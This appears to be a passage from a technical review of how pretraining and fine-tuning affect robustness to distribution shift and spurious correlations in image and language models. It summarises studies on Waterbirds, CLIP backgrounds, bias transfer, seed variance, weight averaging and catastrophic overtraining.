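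The result for the spurious tint makes sense because training rewards accuracy on the reference data, and using the tint raises that accuracy whatever weights the network starts from. This holds even though half of the reference images have random tints, which is plenty of evidence that the tint is unreliable.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also varied the share of images with a class-specific tint. Effective robustness stayed near zero until the share reached 90%, when pretraining began to help. They suggest that counterexamples had become so rare that the shift was nearly out-of-support, and that a pretrained network can learn more from a few counterexamples. They cite a similar finding about language models. The distinction between the two kinds of shift is therefore less sharp in practice than in the theorem.

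The fine-tuning settings also matter. A model that started from CLIP's zero-shot classifier and was trained only briefly or in very small steps kept some effective robustness, even to the spurious tint. Its accuracy was generally lower on both the reference and the shifted data, so few teams would choose those settings. Still, the zero-shot model seems to have had some robustness to the tint, which it lost by learning from the biased images.

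For natural shifts, they compared 55 pretrained models fine-tuned on ImageNet with 78 models trained on ImageNet from scratch. The largest pretrained model had a billion parameters and had learned from two billion image-text pairs. Some of the 55 had substantial effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch, but none had more than 1.80 percentage points of effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

They then used their classifier for telling reference images from shifted ones to split each test set into in-support and out-of-support images. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, pretrained models had much more effective robustness on the out-of-support images. The difference remained after they reweighted the images to make both parts equally difficult. On ImageNetV2, pretrained models had little effective robustness on either part, perhaps because its images are harder than ImageNet's but not unfamiliar.

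This is weaker evidence than the constructed shifts, because very few drawings look like ImageNet photographs. The in-support part of ImageNet-Sketch has only 162 images, compared with 50,727 in the other part, so a single image changes a model's accuracy on the in-support part by 0.6 points. The in-support part of ImageNet-R is also small, with 588 images compared with 29,412.

### Good features with a misleading last layer

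A network that relies on a spurious feature may still be able to recognise the object without it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto pictures of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the standard version, 95% of the training birds have a matching background, and the smallest of the four combinations of bird and background has 56 pictures.

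They fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks on several versions of the dataset and tested each network on images of birds with backgrounds and images of birds against plain grey. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Training pictures | Birds with backgrounds | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% with a matching background | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% with a matching background | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% with a matching background | 38.4% | 94.0% |
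| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained without any mismatched backgrounds did worse than guessing on its worst group, but nearly as well as the other networks when the birds were shown on a grey background. It had learned to recognise the birds, but the background was overriding this in its predictions.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network's output on Waterbirds was roughly the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background. In an invented example, each feature is +1 for water and −1 for land, and the last layer computes 1 × bird + 2 × background. A waterbird on land then scores 1 − 2 = −1 and is misclassified as a landbird. On a grey background, where the background feature is 0, the same bird scores +1 and is classified correctly. Changing the weights to 2 and 0 corrects the first prediction without changing the features.

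Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting, makes this kind of change. They first trained the whole network on the biased data in the ordinary way. They then froze the feature extractor and replaced the last layer with a new one, trained on a small dataset in which every group was equally common. A penalty on the weights encouraged the new layer to give zero weight to unhelpful features. They trained this layer ten times on different balanced subsets and averaged the weights.

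| Dataset and task | Spurious feature | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA, blond or not | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI, whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another | Words such as "no" and "never" | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
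| CivilComments, toxic or not | Mentions of identities | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The average accuracies weight each group by its share of the training data, where the spurious feature is useful, so their fall isn't surprising. Group DRO, an established method that trains the whole network while giving extra weight to the groups it does worst on, had worst-group accuracies of 91.4%, 88.9%, 77.7% and 69.9%. It did clearly better only on MultiNLI, although it needs group labels for all the training data.

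All four networks in the table were pretrained, so the useful features might have come from pretraining rather than from the biased data. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and something harder to recognise in the bottom half. When the top digit predicted the label perfectly in training, the networks had 0% worst-group accuracy. A new last layer could still recover the bottom half if it showed another digit or a piece of clothing. For cars and trucks, this worked well only when at least 1% of the training pictures broke the pattern.

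Retraining the last layer also has limits in large networks. A standard ImageNet network classifies by shape rather than texture in 21.4% of pictures where the two conflict. Training a new last layer on images with altered textures raised this share to 34.0% but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 76.0% to 65.1%. Training the whole network on those images raised the share classified by shape to 81.4%.

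Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, use a new last layer to measure features rather than to repair a model. They trained feature extractors on pictures that paired every car with a handwritten 0 and every plane with a 1. In the shifted pictures the pairing was random. For each frozen extractor they trained one linear head on the reference data and another on a small amount of shifted data, then calculated

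linear head bias = shifted accuracy with the second head − shifted accuracy with the first head

shift sensitivity = reference accuracy with the first head − shifted accuracy with the second head

The table gives the results for telling cars from planes, averaged over methods of each type. The first column of accuracies can be calculated from the other figures.

| How the extractor learned | Shifted accuracy, head from reference data | Shifted accuracy, head from shifted data | Shift sensitivity |
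|---|---|---|---|
| From labels | 50.7% | 51.5% | 47.6 points |
| By matching altered copies of a picture | 51.3% | 86.1% | 13.7 points |
| By compressing and reconstructing pictures | 50.6% | 79.9% | 20.0 points |

With a head trained on the reference data, all three types of extractor had accuracy close to chance, so an ordinary test would have found no difference between them. The second head showed that two of the three had kept information about the vehicle. An extractor trained on labels needed only the digit to predict them, while the other training methods reward features that describe more of the picture. This resembles the case of cars and trucks, where Kirichenko and colleagues' method worked less well. But the second head requires labelled data from the shifted distribution, so its accuracy shows what is possible with the features, not how well a model would do on a shift nobody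 had prepared for.

A last layer trained on biased data can learn to rely on misleading cues, even when the features it uses were learned from a much broader dataset. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared models' performance on images with and without common spurious cues. It reports that CLIP's effective robustness dropped significantly after training a linear head on ImageNet with the image encoder frozen.

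If pretraining helps with unfamiliar inputs and a balanced last layer helps with spurious features, using both might help more. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on satellite images, training on images from 2002 to 2012 and testing on images from 2016 and 2017. They measured accuracy in the region of the world where the model did worst. Starting from CLIP gave some effective robustness, as did applying Deep Feature Reweighting, and doing both gave the most. The two methods mostly corrected errors on different images, which supports the idea that they address different failures.

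They also tried correcting the fine-tuning data. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so gender helps to predict hair colour. They took photographs of women and used an image generator to make a second version of each with the other hair colour, leaving everything else unchanged. A CLIP model fine-tuned on just 64 of these images had high accuracy and high effective robustness, while the same model fine-tuned on all of CelebA had very little effective robustness.

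Models trained from scratch on the edited images were also robust, but they were much less accurate than the pretrained model, even with many more images, and generalised less well from women to men. Balancing the numbers of blond and non-blond women without editing any pictures also worked, but less well. A small, clean dataset can therefore be enough, but the model's behaviour then depends more on pretraining.

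### Biases that survive fine-tuning

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, planted a bias in ImageNet and followed it through to other tasks. They added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs without changing the labels, and pretrained a network on the result. They then adapted the network to datasets that contained no such squares. Their measure was

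attack success rate = share of correctly classified images that the model gets wrong once the square is added

They compared this rate with that of a network pretrained on ordinary ImageNet. When they trained only a new linear layer on frozen features, the planted bias raised the rate across a range of downstream datasets. Full fine-tuning weakened the effect but did not remove it, and the effect was weaker still in architectures other than the small one they used for most experiments.

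The bias survives fine-tuning for the same reason that useful knowledge from pretraining does. If the fine-tuning images contain no squares, they provide no training signal to change the network's response to squares. Salman and colleagues make this argument for a linear model, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues' theorem relies on essentially the same mechanism.

Planting the square in more dog photographs made the pretrained network more sensitive to it. But the adapted network's sensitivity had no clear relation to the number of planted squares, and planting the square in a small fraction of the pretraining images was enough to cause the bias.

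They then tried to remove the bias by adding squares to the fine-tuning images at random, so that the squares did not predict the label. This worked with full fine-tuning but only partly with frozen features, even though Deep Feature Reweighting succeeds with frozen features and balanced data. One possible explanation is that a linear layer can ignore the square only if the features represent it separately. If the same feature responds to fur and to yellow squares, a classifier that needs that feature to detect fur will also respond to squares.

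Planted squares are rather artificial, so Salman and colleagues also used biases that occur in real photographs. In one experiment, they pretrained a network to tell cats from dogs using pictures in which people appeared with the dogs but never with the cats. They then fine-tuned it on 485 pictures of cats and 485 of dogs, none with people. People in a picture still strongly affected the network's predictions, whether they froze the pretrained features or fine-tuned the whole network.

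In another experiment, they pretrained a network to tell old faces from young ones, using 4,000 old men and 4,000 young women but only 1,000 young men and 1,000 old women. They then fine-tuned it on women only, half old and half young. The network was still more likely to call a man old. With frozen features, this bias remained even after they added men to the fine-tuning data and balanced the ages.

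Cohen-Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned on women only, and their hair-colour model generalised well to men. Neither fine-tuning dataset included men, so each model's predictions for men depended largely on its pretraining. CLIP's pretraining was good enough for judging hair colour, but most of the men in the other network's pretraining data were old.

Even pretraining on ordinary ImageNet leaves biases of this sort. Salman and colleagues overlaid a tennis ball or a chain-link fence pattern on images from CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include neither object. Networks pretrained on ImageNet shifted their predictions heavily towards particular classes, both with frozen features and after full fine-tuning, while networks trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch did not. Cohen-Wang and colleagues accept this as a case where pretraining makes a network worse at extrapolating. The experiment shows that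 the sensitivity exists but doesn't measure how many errors it would cause in practice, since few photographs of frogs or lorries include a tennis ball.

### Backgrounds learned from the web

A collection of web images is too large for anyone to check for all such patterns. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, looked for them by testing trained models. They collected photographs of animals from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife observations, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They kept each species for which a particular CLIP model did more than five points better on one background than on another. The resulting test set, CounterAnimal, has 7,174 photographs with the easier backgrounds and 5,926 with the harder ones, from 45 classes. The CLIP model recognised 97.62% of polar bears on snow but 70.91% of those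 on grass.

The table gives results for some of the other models they tested. All six are vision transformers (ViTs), in sizes B, L and bigG from smallest to largest.

| Model | Pretraining data | Easy photographs | Hard photographs | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION, 400 million pairs | 73.11% | 52.17% | 20.94 points |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION, 2 billion pairs | 73.18% | 53.18% | 20.00 points |
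| ViT-B/16 | DFN, 2 billion strictly filtered pairs | 85.03% | 70.61% | 14.42 points |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION, 2 billion pairs | 82.23% | 66.27% | 15.96 points |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION, 2 billion pairs | 87.57% | 76.96% | 10.61 points |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, with labels | 84.97% | 74.98% | 9.99 points |

Every CLIP model did worse on the hard photographs, including OpenAI's, which were trained on a different dataset. Training on five times as much LAION data hardly changed the drop, but larger networks and stricter data filtering reduced it. Wang and colleagues report that these conclusions also hold for effective robustness, so higher accuracy alone doesn't explain them.

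The ImageNet models had smaller drops in accuracy than CLIP models of similar size, the opposite of what usually happens on variants of ImageNet. But Wang and colleagues chose the photographs because a CLIP model failed on them, which puts CLIP models at a disadvantage. They argue that the usual tests put ImageNet models at a disadvantage instead, because their creators designed them around those models' weaknesses. CounterAnimal is better evidence that CLIP models share certain failures than that ImageNet models are more robust in general.

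*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that reliance on backgrounds can't be the only reason for the drops. Some of CounterAnimal's pairs suggest another possible reason, which is that the animal's pose changes along with the background. Its easy flamingos are in water and its hard ones are in the sky, and a flying flamingo looks very different from a wading one against any background.

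The Waterbirds dataset avoids this problem by pasting birds onto different backgrounds, so the bird itself stays the same. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested OpenAI's CLIP on Waterbirds. CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land, compared with 90.5% of landbirds on water and 99.1% on land. At least one CLIP model therefore relies on backgrounds, even if this doesn't account for the whole drop on CounterAnimal.

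*From What to How* (2025) reported more favourable results for CLIP, finding its models more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers. But they were significantly worse at handling words with several meanings, such as "crane", and images that contain written text. Larger CLIP models did better on all of these. Training CLIP with captions may have replaced some of the usual weaknesses of image classifiers with others that involve language.

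Wang and colleagues also tested whether CLIP's contrastive loss protects against misleading fine-tuning data. They used it to fine-tune CLIP models on a dataset of nine kinds of object, each of which had its own background colour 80% of the time. These models were not noticeably more robust than models fine-tuned on class labels, even when the captions named the background colour. This agrees with the results for the spurious tint. Wang and colleagues also prove that training a linear version of CLIP matches captions to backgrounds if the correlation is nearly perfect and the background signal is strong enough.

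### Language models and a missing correlation

Language models are usually pretrained on general text and then instruction-tuned, which means fine-tuned on examples of requests with suitable answers. A bias could come from either stage. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), separated the effects of the two stages by studying more than 30 cognitive biases. These are systematic errors of judgement like those psychologists find in people, such as preferring a treatment with 90% survival to one with 10% mortality.

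Their method, cross-tuning, swaps the instruction data between pretrained models. Models A and B and datasets 1 and 2 give four combinations (A1, A2, B1 and B2). A1 would resemble B1 if instruction tuning determined the biases, and A2 if pretraining did. They also repeated the tuning with different random seeds, because two runs on the same data can differ by chance. Chance had some effect, but models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models that shared only their instruction data.

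This result is about pretrained models as a whole. Swapping instruction data cannot show that the pretraining text causes the biases, because two pretrained models can also differ in architecture and size.

A study of social biases in CLIP models, also from 2025, seems to conflict with this. Over 28 comparisons, it found no reliable correlation between bias in the pretrained models and bias after adaptation to downstream tasks. If pretrained models pass on their biases, one might expect more biased ones to produce more biased downstream models.

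But a bias can pass from pretraining to the adapted network even when sensitivity to it before adaptation doesn't correlate with sensitivity after. When Salman and colleagues planted more yellow squares in the pretraining data, the pretrained network became more sensitive to them, but the adapted networks showed no matching trend. Comparing sensitivity before and after adaptation would therefore reveal little, although comparison with a clean network shows that the squares had an effect.

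A correlation is also hard to find when all the pretrained models have similar biases. The CLIP models in Wang and colleagues' tests all did worse on the same hard photographs. *Spuriosity Rankings* reports that spurious cues tend to affect the same classes in different models, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. If the pretrained models have much the same bias, differences between downstream models may come mostly from the fine-tuning data and chance.

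The lack of correlation suggests that a low bias score for a pretrained CLIP model is not a good reason to expect a less biased downstream model. A team choosing between models would learn more by adapting each one and testing the result, for example by checking whether its predictions change when a person appears next to the cat.

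## Experiments that keep the data and change the features

It is worth testing each model after adaptation, even when all the candidates were pretrained on the same data, because training is partly random. The random seed determines a network's initial weights and the order in which it receives the data. If changing only the seed changes how well the adapted model generalises, the choice of dataset can't explain the difference.

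### Same data, different generalisation

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned Google's language model BERT 100 times on MultiNLI, a dataset for predicting whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on new MultiNLI examples ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. They then tested the models on HANS, a test set that includes pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". The second sentence doesn't follow from the first, but a model that only compares words will predict that it does. Accuracy on pairs of this kind ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

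*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) explains that all 100 models started from one pretrained BERT. They differed only in the initial weights of the new classifier and the random batches of fine-tuning data. The same pretrained features could therefore lead to a model that used grammar or one that compared words. Later work found that the two groups of models lie in separate regions of low loss, called basins, with higher loss between them.

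Some variation between runs comes from luck with the particular test examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on another sentence-pair task. For the smaller BERT, the test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but only an estimated 0.21 points would remain with unlimited test data. For the larger BERT, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. A range of 66 points is much too wide to be explained by luck with the test examples.

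The pretraining seed can matter too. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, cite *The MultiBERTs* (2021), a set of BERT reproductions, as evidence that the seed's effect persists after fine-tuning, but they note that earlier studies did not isolate the cause.

### Pretraining the same network 278 times

Yang and Park built a small artificial world in which the ideal features are known, because pretraining real language models repeatedly is expensive and nobody knows what their features should look like. The world contains 5,175 cities, each with two coordinates on a flat map. The pretraining text contains seven kinds of geometric facts about the cities, such as the distance between two of them. It identifies each city by number and never includes its coordinates, so the network has to infer the map from the facts.

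Yang and Park pretrained a six-layer transformer on this text 278 times, changing only the seed, and fine-tuned each network on a new task. Given four cities, the network had to find the angle between the line from the first to the second and the line from the third to the fourth, to within 10 degrees. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The shifted test combined cities from both groups, which requires features that place both groups on one map. Always giving the most common angle would score 10%, and Yang and Park counted only scores above 20.5% as generalisation.

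The final pretraining losses all fell within a 5% band, but accuracy on the shifted test ranged from 7% to 50%. Of the 278 networks, 216 scored 20.5% or lower and only 15 reached 30%. Most of them had still learned the fine-tuning task, with a median accuracy of 89% on new questions about a single group.

Pretraining loss poorly predicted which networks would generalise. Only two of the 15 best networks were among the 27 with the lowest loss, about as many as expected by chance. The differences in generalisation also remained when Yang and Park fine-tuned the networks from earlier checkpoints, taken when each network first reached the same loss.

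To compare the two sources of chance, they fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen networks ten times each. The pretraining seed accounted for about 74% of the variance in generalisation. That share could be very different for other tasks, since the BERT models varied widely even though they all shared the same pretraining seed.

Yang and Park combined the initial weights of each of ten runs with the data orders of the others, pretraining a new network for each combination. A run's original score did not predict how well its initial weights worked with other data orders, or how well its data order worked with other initial weights. This is tentative evidence that a good seed depends on how the initial weights and data order interact, since they pretrained each combination only once.

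### Supplying or copying better features

These results show that networks with the same data generalise differently, but they don't show that the features are responsible. Yang and Park tested whether they are by giving the network each city's true coordinates during both pretraining and fine-tuning. They used a learned linear function to turn the two coordinates into 128 numbers, which they added to the network's internal vector for that city at every layer after the first. Average accuracy on the shifted test rose from 17% to 90%.

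The added coordinates could have helped just by giving each city a distinctive label. A control experiment tested this by shuffling the coordinates so that each city always had the same wrong location. These networks also learned the fine-tuning task, but their shifted accuracy stayed at 17%, so the gain came from the correct geometry. Removing the coordinates at test time reduced accuracy to chance or below. The experiment therefore shows how well fine-tuning can work with the right features, but not that a network could learn such features from the text. Its scores are not directly comparable with those of the 278 networks because it used separate code and slightly different pretraining tasks.

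The next experiment used features that a network had learned for itself. Distillation trains one network, the recipient, to imitate another, the teacher. The teacher was one of the three best networks and the recipients were poor ones. Yang and Park first continued the recipient's pretraining on ordinary text with an additional loss,

representation distillation loss = ‖recipient's layer-5 vector − teacher's layer-5 vector‖²,

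and kept this loss in place during fine-tuning. For comparison, they trained recipients to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token, which is called behaviour distillation. The table gives accuracy on the shifted test. The third recipient had learned from pretraining text that never related a city in the Americas to one elsewhere.

| Method | First recipient | Second recipient | Recipient with unrelated groups |
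|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 9.6% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Behaviour distillation | 7.3% | 7.3% | 7.8% |
| Representation distillation | 28.0% | 27.1% | 32.0% |

Behaviour distillation made the recipients' predictions more like the teacher's, but there was little room for improvement. The first two recipients already agreed with the teacher on the most likely next token 81% of the time, and distillation raised this to 83% or 84%. Many arrangements of the internal vectors can produce nearly the same predictions on the pretraining text, and only some of them help with the new task.

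The improvement depended on the teacher throughout training. When Yang and Park dropped the distillation loss during fine-tuning, the first recipient briefly reached 20% before falling to 13%, and the second reached only 10%. Ordinary fine-tuning apparently undid much of what the recipients had copied from the teacher.

Another experiment paired 274 different teachers with one recipient. The recipient's accuracy had a correlation of 0.70 with the teacher's own accuracy on shifted data when the teacher was fine-tuned with a penalty on changes to its layer-5 features. In a smaller test with 29 teachers, the gains did not rise with the teachers' accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning. Some networks may therefore have good features that ordinary fine-tuning damages.

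Fine-tuning under this penalty also made accuracy on the ordinary test a better predictor of shifted accuracy, raising the correlation between them from 0.51 to 0.67. Networks with poor features could otherwise fit the fine-tuning data by reshaping those features. With the penalty, ordinary test accuracy within a single group ranged from 10% to 86%. A team with no shifted data could use ordinary test accuracy after this kind of fine-tuning as a rough check on whether the pretrained features suit a task.

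The pretraining data still mattered. In this world, text that related the two groups made generalisation possible but did not guarantee it. Of the 278 networks whose pretraining text mixed the groups, 62 scored above 20.5% on the shifted test, while none of the 30 whose text kept them apart did. Providing the missing facts after pretraining did not help, since none of 25 further runs passed that threshold.

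### Does this happen in real language models?

Yang and Park repeated the distillation test with Pythia, a family of openly released language models. Ten versions of the 160-million-parameter Pythia-160M differ only in their pretraining seeds, as do ten versions of the 410-million-parameter Pythia-410M. The fine-tuning text described 400 invented people, the cities they lived in and the countries those cities were in. For 240 of the people, it also included questions about which country they lived in. The shifted test asked the same question about the other 160, so the model had to combine two facts it had learned separately.

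After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% across the ten smaller models and from 30% to 54% across the larger ones. Copying a stronger model's features at layer 10 of 12 raised the weakest smaller model's average from 22.2% to 40.3%, while holding that model to its own original features at the same layer gave 25.6%. Copying features at layer 2 had no extra benefit.

For the larger models, distillation at layers 20 and 22 of 24 raised one recipient from 27.8% to between 47% and 56%, and another from 37.0% to between 48% and 55%. In 22 of the 24 combinations of teacher, recipient, layer and strength tested at these depths, every distilled run did better than every run held to its own features.

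These gains may be somewhat overstated. Yang and Park changed the settings after seeing that an earlier attempt, with shallower layers and stronger distillation, had not beaten the control. They also report the best accuracy a model reached on shifted test data during fine-tuning, which a team without such data could not identify. They treated the control runs in the same way, so this choice is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

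The evidence so far comes only from small transformers, mostly on one synthetic task, and does not cover image networks. Yang and Park could not identify which property makes features good. Simple geometric summaries of the features barely correlated with generalisation. Their best predictor, a linear probe for the task's answer, placed only seven of the 15 best networks in its top tenth.

### How much adaptation methods preserve

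A team usually has to work with one released network, so it can choose the adaptation method but not the pretraining seed. Kumar and colleagues compared three adaptation methods on ten distribution shifts, including sketches, satellite images and new types of animal. They started from good features, either CLIP's or those of MoCo-v2, which learns from unlabelled images. The table gives average accuracy.

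| Method | Reference data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 83% | 66% |
| Full fine-tuning | 85% | 59% |
| Linear probe, then full fine-tuning | About 86% | About 69% |

The results in the first two rows are consistent with the paper's proof that full fine-tuning can distort good features. The combined method, which did best on average, changed the features 10 to 100 times less than ordinary full fine-tuning.

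Full fine-tuning could still do better than linear probes on shifted data when the shift was small, as with CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set closely modelled on CIFAR-10. It could also do better when the pretrained features were worse, as with the older MoCo-v1. In both cases, changing the features risks less harm.

Freezing the features doesn't always preserve robustness either. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) reports that a large CLIP model used zero-shot had 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 73.3% on five shifted test sets. With a linear classifier trained on ImageNet, its accuracy rose to 85.4% on ImageNet but fell to an average of 71.8% on the shifted sets. The image features were the same in both cases, so the new classifier caused the drop.

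Their own method fine-tunes the network and then averages each of its weights with the corresponding weight from before fine-tuning:

averaged weights = (1 − α) × zero-shot weights + α × fine-tuned weights

With α = 0.5, a weight that fine-tuning changed from 0.2 to 0.6 becomes 0.4. The result is a single network, so it takes no more compute to run than the fine-tuned model. Averaging improved accuracy on the five shifted versions of ImageNet by four to six points over earlier methods, and it also raised accuracy on ImageNet itself by 1.6 points.

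Wortsman and colleagues tested six more shifts with α = 0.5. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, averaging improved performance on camera-trap images by 6.2 points and on satellite images by 3.5. Across the six shifts, the gains ranged from 1.7 to 23.2 points, and performance on the reference data never fell by more than 0.3 points.

It is rather surprising that averaging weights works, since the average of two separately trained networks is typically no better than an untrained one. Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high along the straight line between the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights, probably because fine-tuning started from the zero-shot weights. But the fine-tuned BERT models also started from the same pretrained network and still ended up in separate basins, so a common starting point doesn't guarantee that averaging will work.

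Averaging also makes choosing fine-tuning settings less risky. Wortsman and colleagues found that small changes to these settings could alter robustness substantially, and that reference accuracy alone did not identify the best ones. Larger training steps often improved reference accuracy while making the model much worse on shifted data.

*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies the method to language models fine-tuned to solve mathematics problems. As fine-tuning continues, such models get better at answering on the first attempt but produce less varied solutions. Averaging the weights kept both the first-attempt accuracy and the variety. These tests concern the variety of solutions more than robustness to distribution shift.

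A method can only preserve robustness that the pretrained network already has. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) adapted CLIP to new tasks and then applied shifts of increasing strength. If a shift was rare in CLIP's pretraining data, even a mild version could reduce accuracy disproportionately compared with models trained from scratch. Training the adapted model further on shifted images made it more robust in general.

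### Frozen, partly tuned and fully tuned features in robots

A model-based reinforcement learning agent learns from rewards by trial and error, and also learns to predict the results of its actions. An earlier study found that these agents generalised worse with frozen pretrained image features than with features learned from scratch. Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025), in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, suspected that the study's test conditions differed too little from training, because the agents had already trained on other changes of the same kind.

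Another study replaced the image encoder of the DreamerV3 agent with either DINOv2 or CLIP, then froze the encoder, fine-tuned the last quarter of its layers, or fine-tuned all of it. In one task, where a simulated robot arm picked up objects from a table, new objects and positions lowered the return (the total reward) by only 4.7% on average. The agent trained from scratch did best, which agrees with the earlier study.

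Changing the table from light to dark wood had a much larger effect. The agent trained from scratch and those with fully fine-tuned encoders did worse than an agent acting at random, and tended to turn the arm's camera away from the table. The agents with frozen or partly tuned encoders kept a high return. The best of them, which used a partly tuned DINOv2, lost 28% of its return.

In a driving task, agents trained in clear weather were tested in worse conditions. The agent trained from scratch lost 79% of its return in moderately bad weather and 87% in dark, foggy conditions. The agent with a frozen DINOv2 lost 6% and 33%, respectively. Full fine-tuning preserved much of the return in the milder conditions but not in the harsher ones. Frozen CLIP features worked poorly even in clear weather, perhaps because they contain too little information about where things are.

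Jones and colleagues measured forgetting by testing how well each encoder's features could classify ImageNet photographs after the agent was trained. The better the features did, the better the agent coped with the hardest shifts, with correlations of 0.92 for driving and 0.86 for the table. In three of four comparisons, however, the partly tuned encoder did better under the hardest shift than the frozen one, which forgets nothing. A little tuning seems to help the agent with its task without destroying what the encoder learned in pretraining.

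The comparison with agents trained from scratch is less clear because their encoders were smaller and had a different architecture. Comparing frozen, partly tuned and fully tuned versions of the same encoder avoids this problem, but each version had only three training runs, and each correlation was calculated from only a few averages.

### When longer pretraining makes features easier to damage

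Fine-tuning can also do more damage to some pretrained networks than to others. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied copies of OLMo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters, saved at different points in pretraining. The model improved steadily during pretraining. But after instruction tuning, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion, by up to 3% on a test of following instructions and about 2% on science questions. Overall, it performed about as well as a copy pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

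Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. The science questions are a different task from instruction tuning, so the result shows more forgetting, not lower effective robustness. They found no decline in the larger OLMo-7B when it was pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. But that is about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for the smaller model, so a decline might still appear with longer pretraining.

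One hypothesis is that longer pretraining makes a network more sensitive to any change in its weights. To test this, researchers pretrained small models on between 4 and 128 billion tokens of web text, then added random noise of the same size to each model's weights. The noise damaged predictions more in models pretrained on more tokens, and eventually this extra damage outweighed the benefit of longer pretraining. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, had a similar effect.

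A two-layer linear network shows how this could happen. During pretraining, it learns the strongest features first and weaker ones later. If noise with standard deviation γ then disturbs the weights of a network with d inputs, learning one more feature of strength σ changes the error by

change in error = (2dγ² − σ) × σ

Learning a feature of strength σ removes σ² from the error, but it also gives the noise another way to affect the output, which adds 2dγ²σ. If 2dγ² is 0.5, learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the error by 3, but learning one of strength 0.1 raises it by 0.04. Once only weak features remain to be learned, further pretraining makes the disturbed network worse, although it would still improve the undisturbed one. Springer and colleagues prove a related result for fine-tuning on a sufficiently different task.

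The main reply, *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026), disputes the role of the number of tokens and points to the learning rate, or step size, which usually falls during pretraining. In theory, training with large steps can't settle where the loss rises steeply around the weights, a property called sharpness. Smaller steps allow the network to settle in sharper regions, where later changes to the weights do more damage.

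Rofin and colleagues' best evidence comes from SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it at the end. Estimated sharpness stayed flat while the rate was constant, even as the model trained on more tokens, then rose steeply as the rate fell. Forgetting after fine-tuning increased at the same point. They acknowledge that such correlations don't prove that the falling rate caused the sharpness.

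The later OLMo-1B checkpoints had both more training tokens and a lower learning rate, so those results can't show which one increased sensitivity. Springer and colleagues avoided this problem in their small models by reducing the rate to zero in every run, and longer pretraining still increased sensitivity. But the longer runs also spent more steps at low rates, so the number of tokens may not be the direct cause.

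The learning rate used for fine-tuning matters under either explanation. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models with about a billion parameters each and compared runs that had reached the same training loss. Runs that took smaller steps changed the features less and caused less forgetting. Doubling the size of a step roughly doubled the change in the features but less than doubled the improvement in the loss, so larger steps changed the features more for the same improvement.

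Rofin and colleagues recommend fine-tuning with the smallest learning rate that still gives good performance on the new task. They also suggest lowering the learning rate less, or for a shorter time, during pretraining. However, Springer and colleagues found that a small learning rate in fine-tuning could leave a model worse at the task it was meant to learn.

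## What comparisons of many released models show

Comparisons of released networks can help a team choose which pretrained network to use. They rarely show why one network is more robust than another, because the networks usually differ in pretraining data, size, architecture and training objective all at once.

### How closely models follow the line

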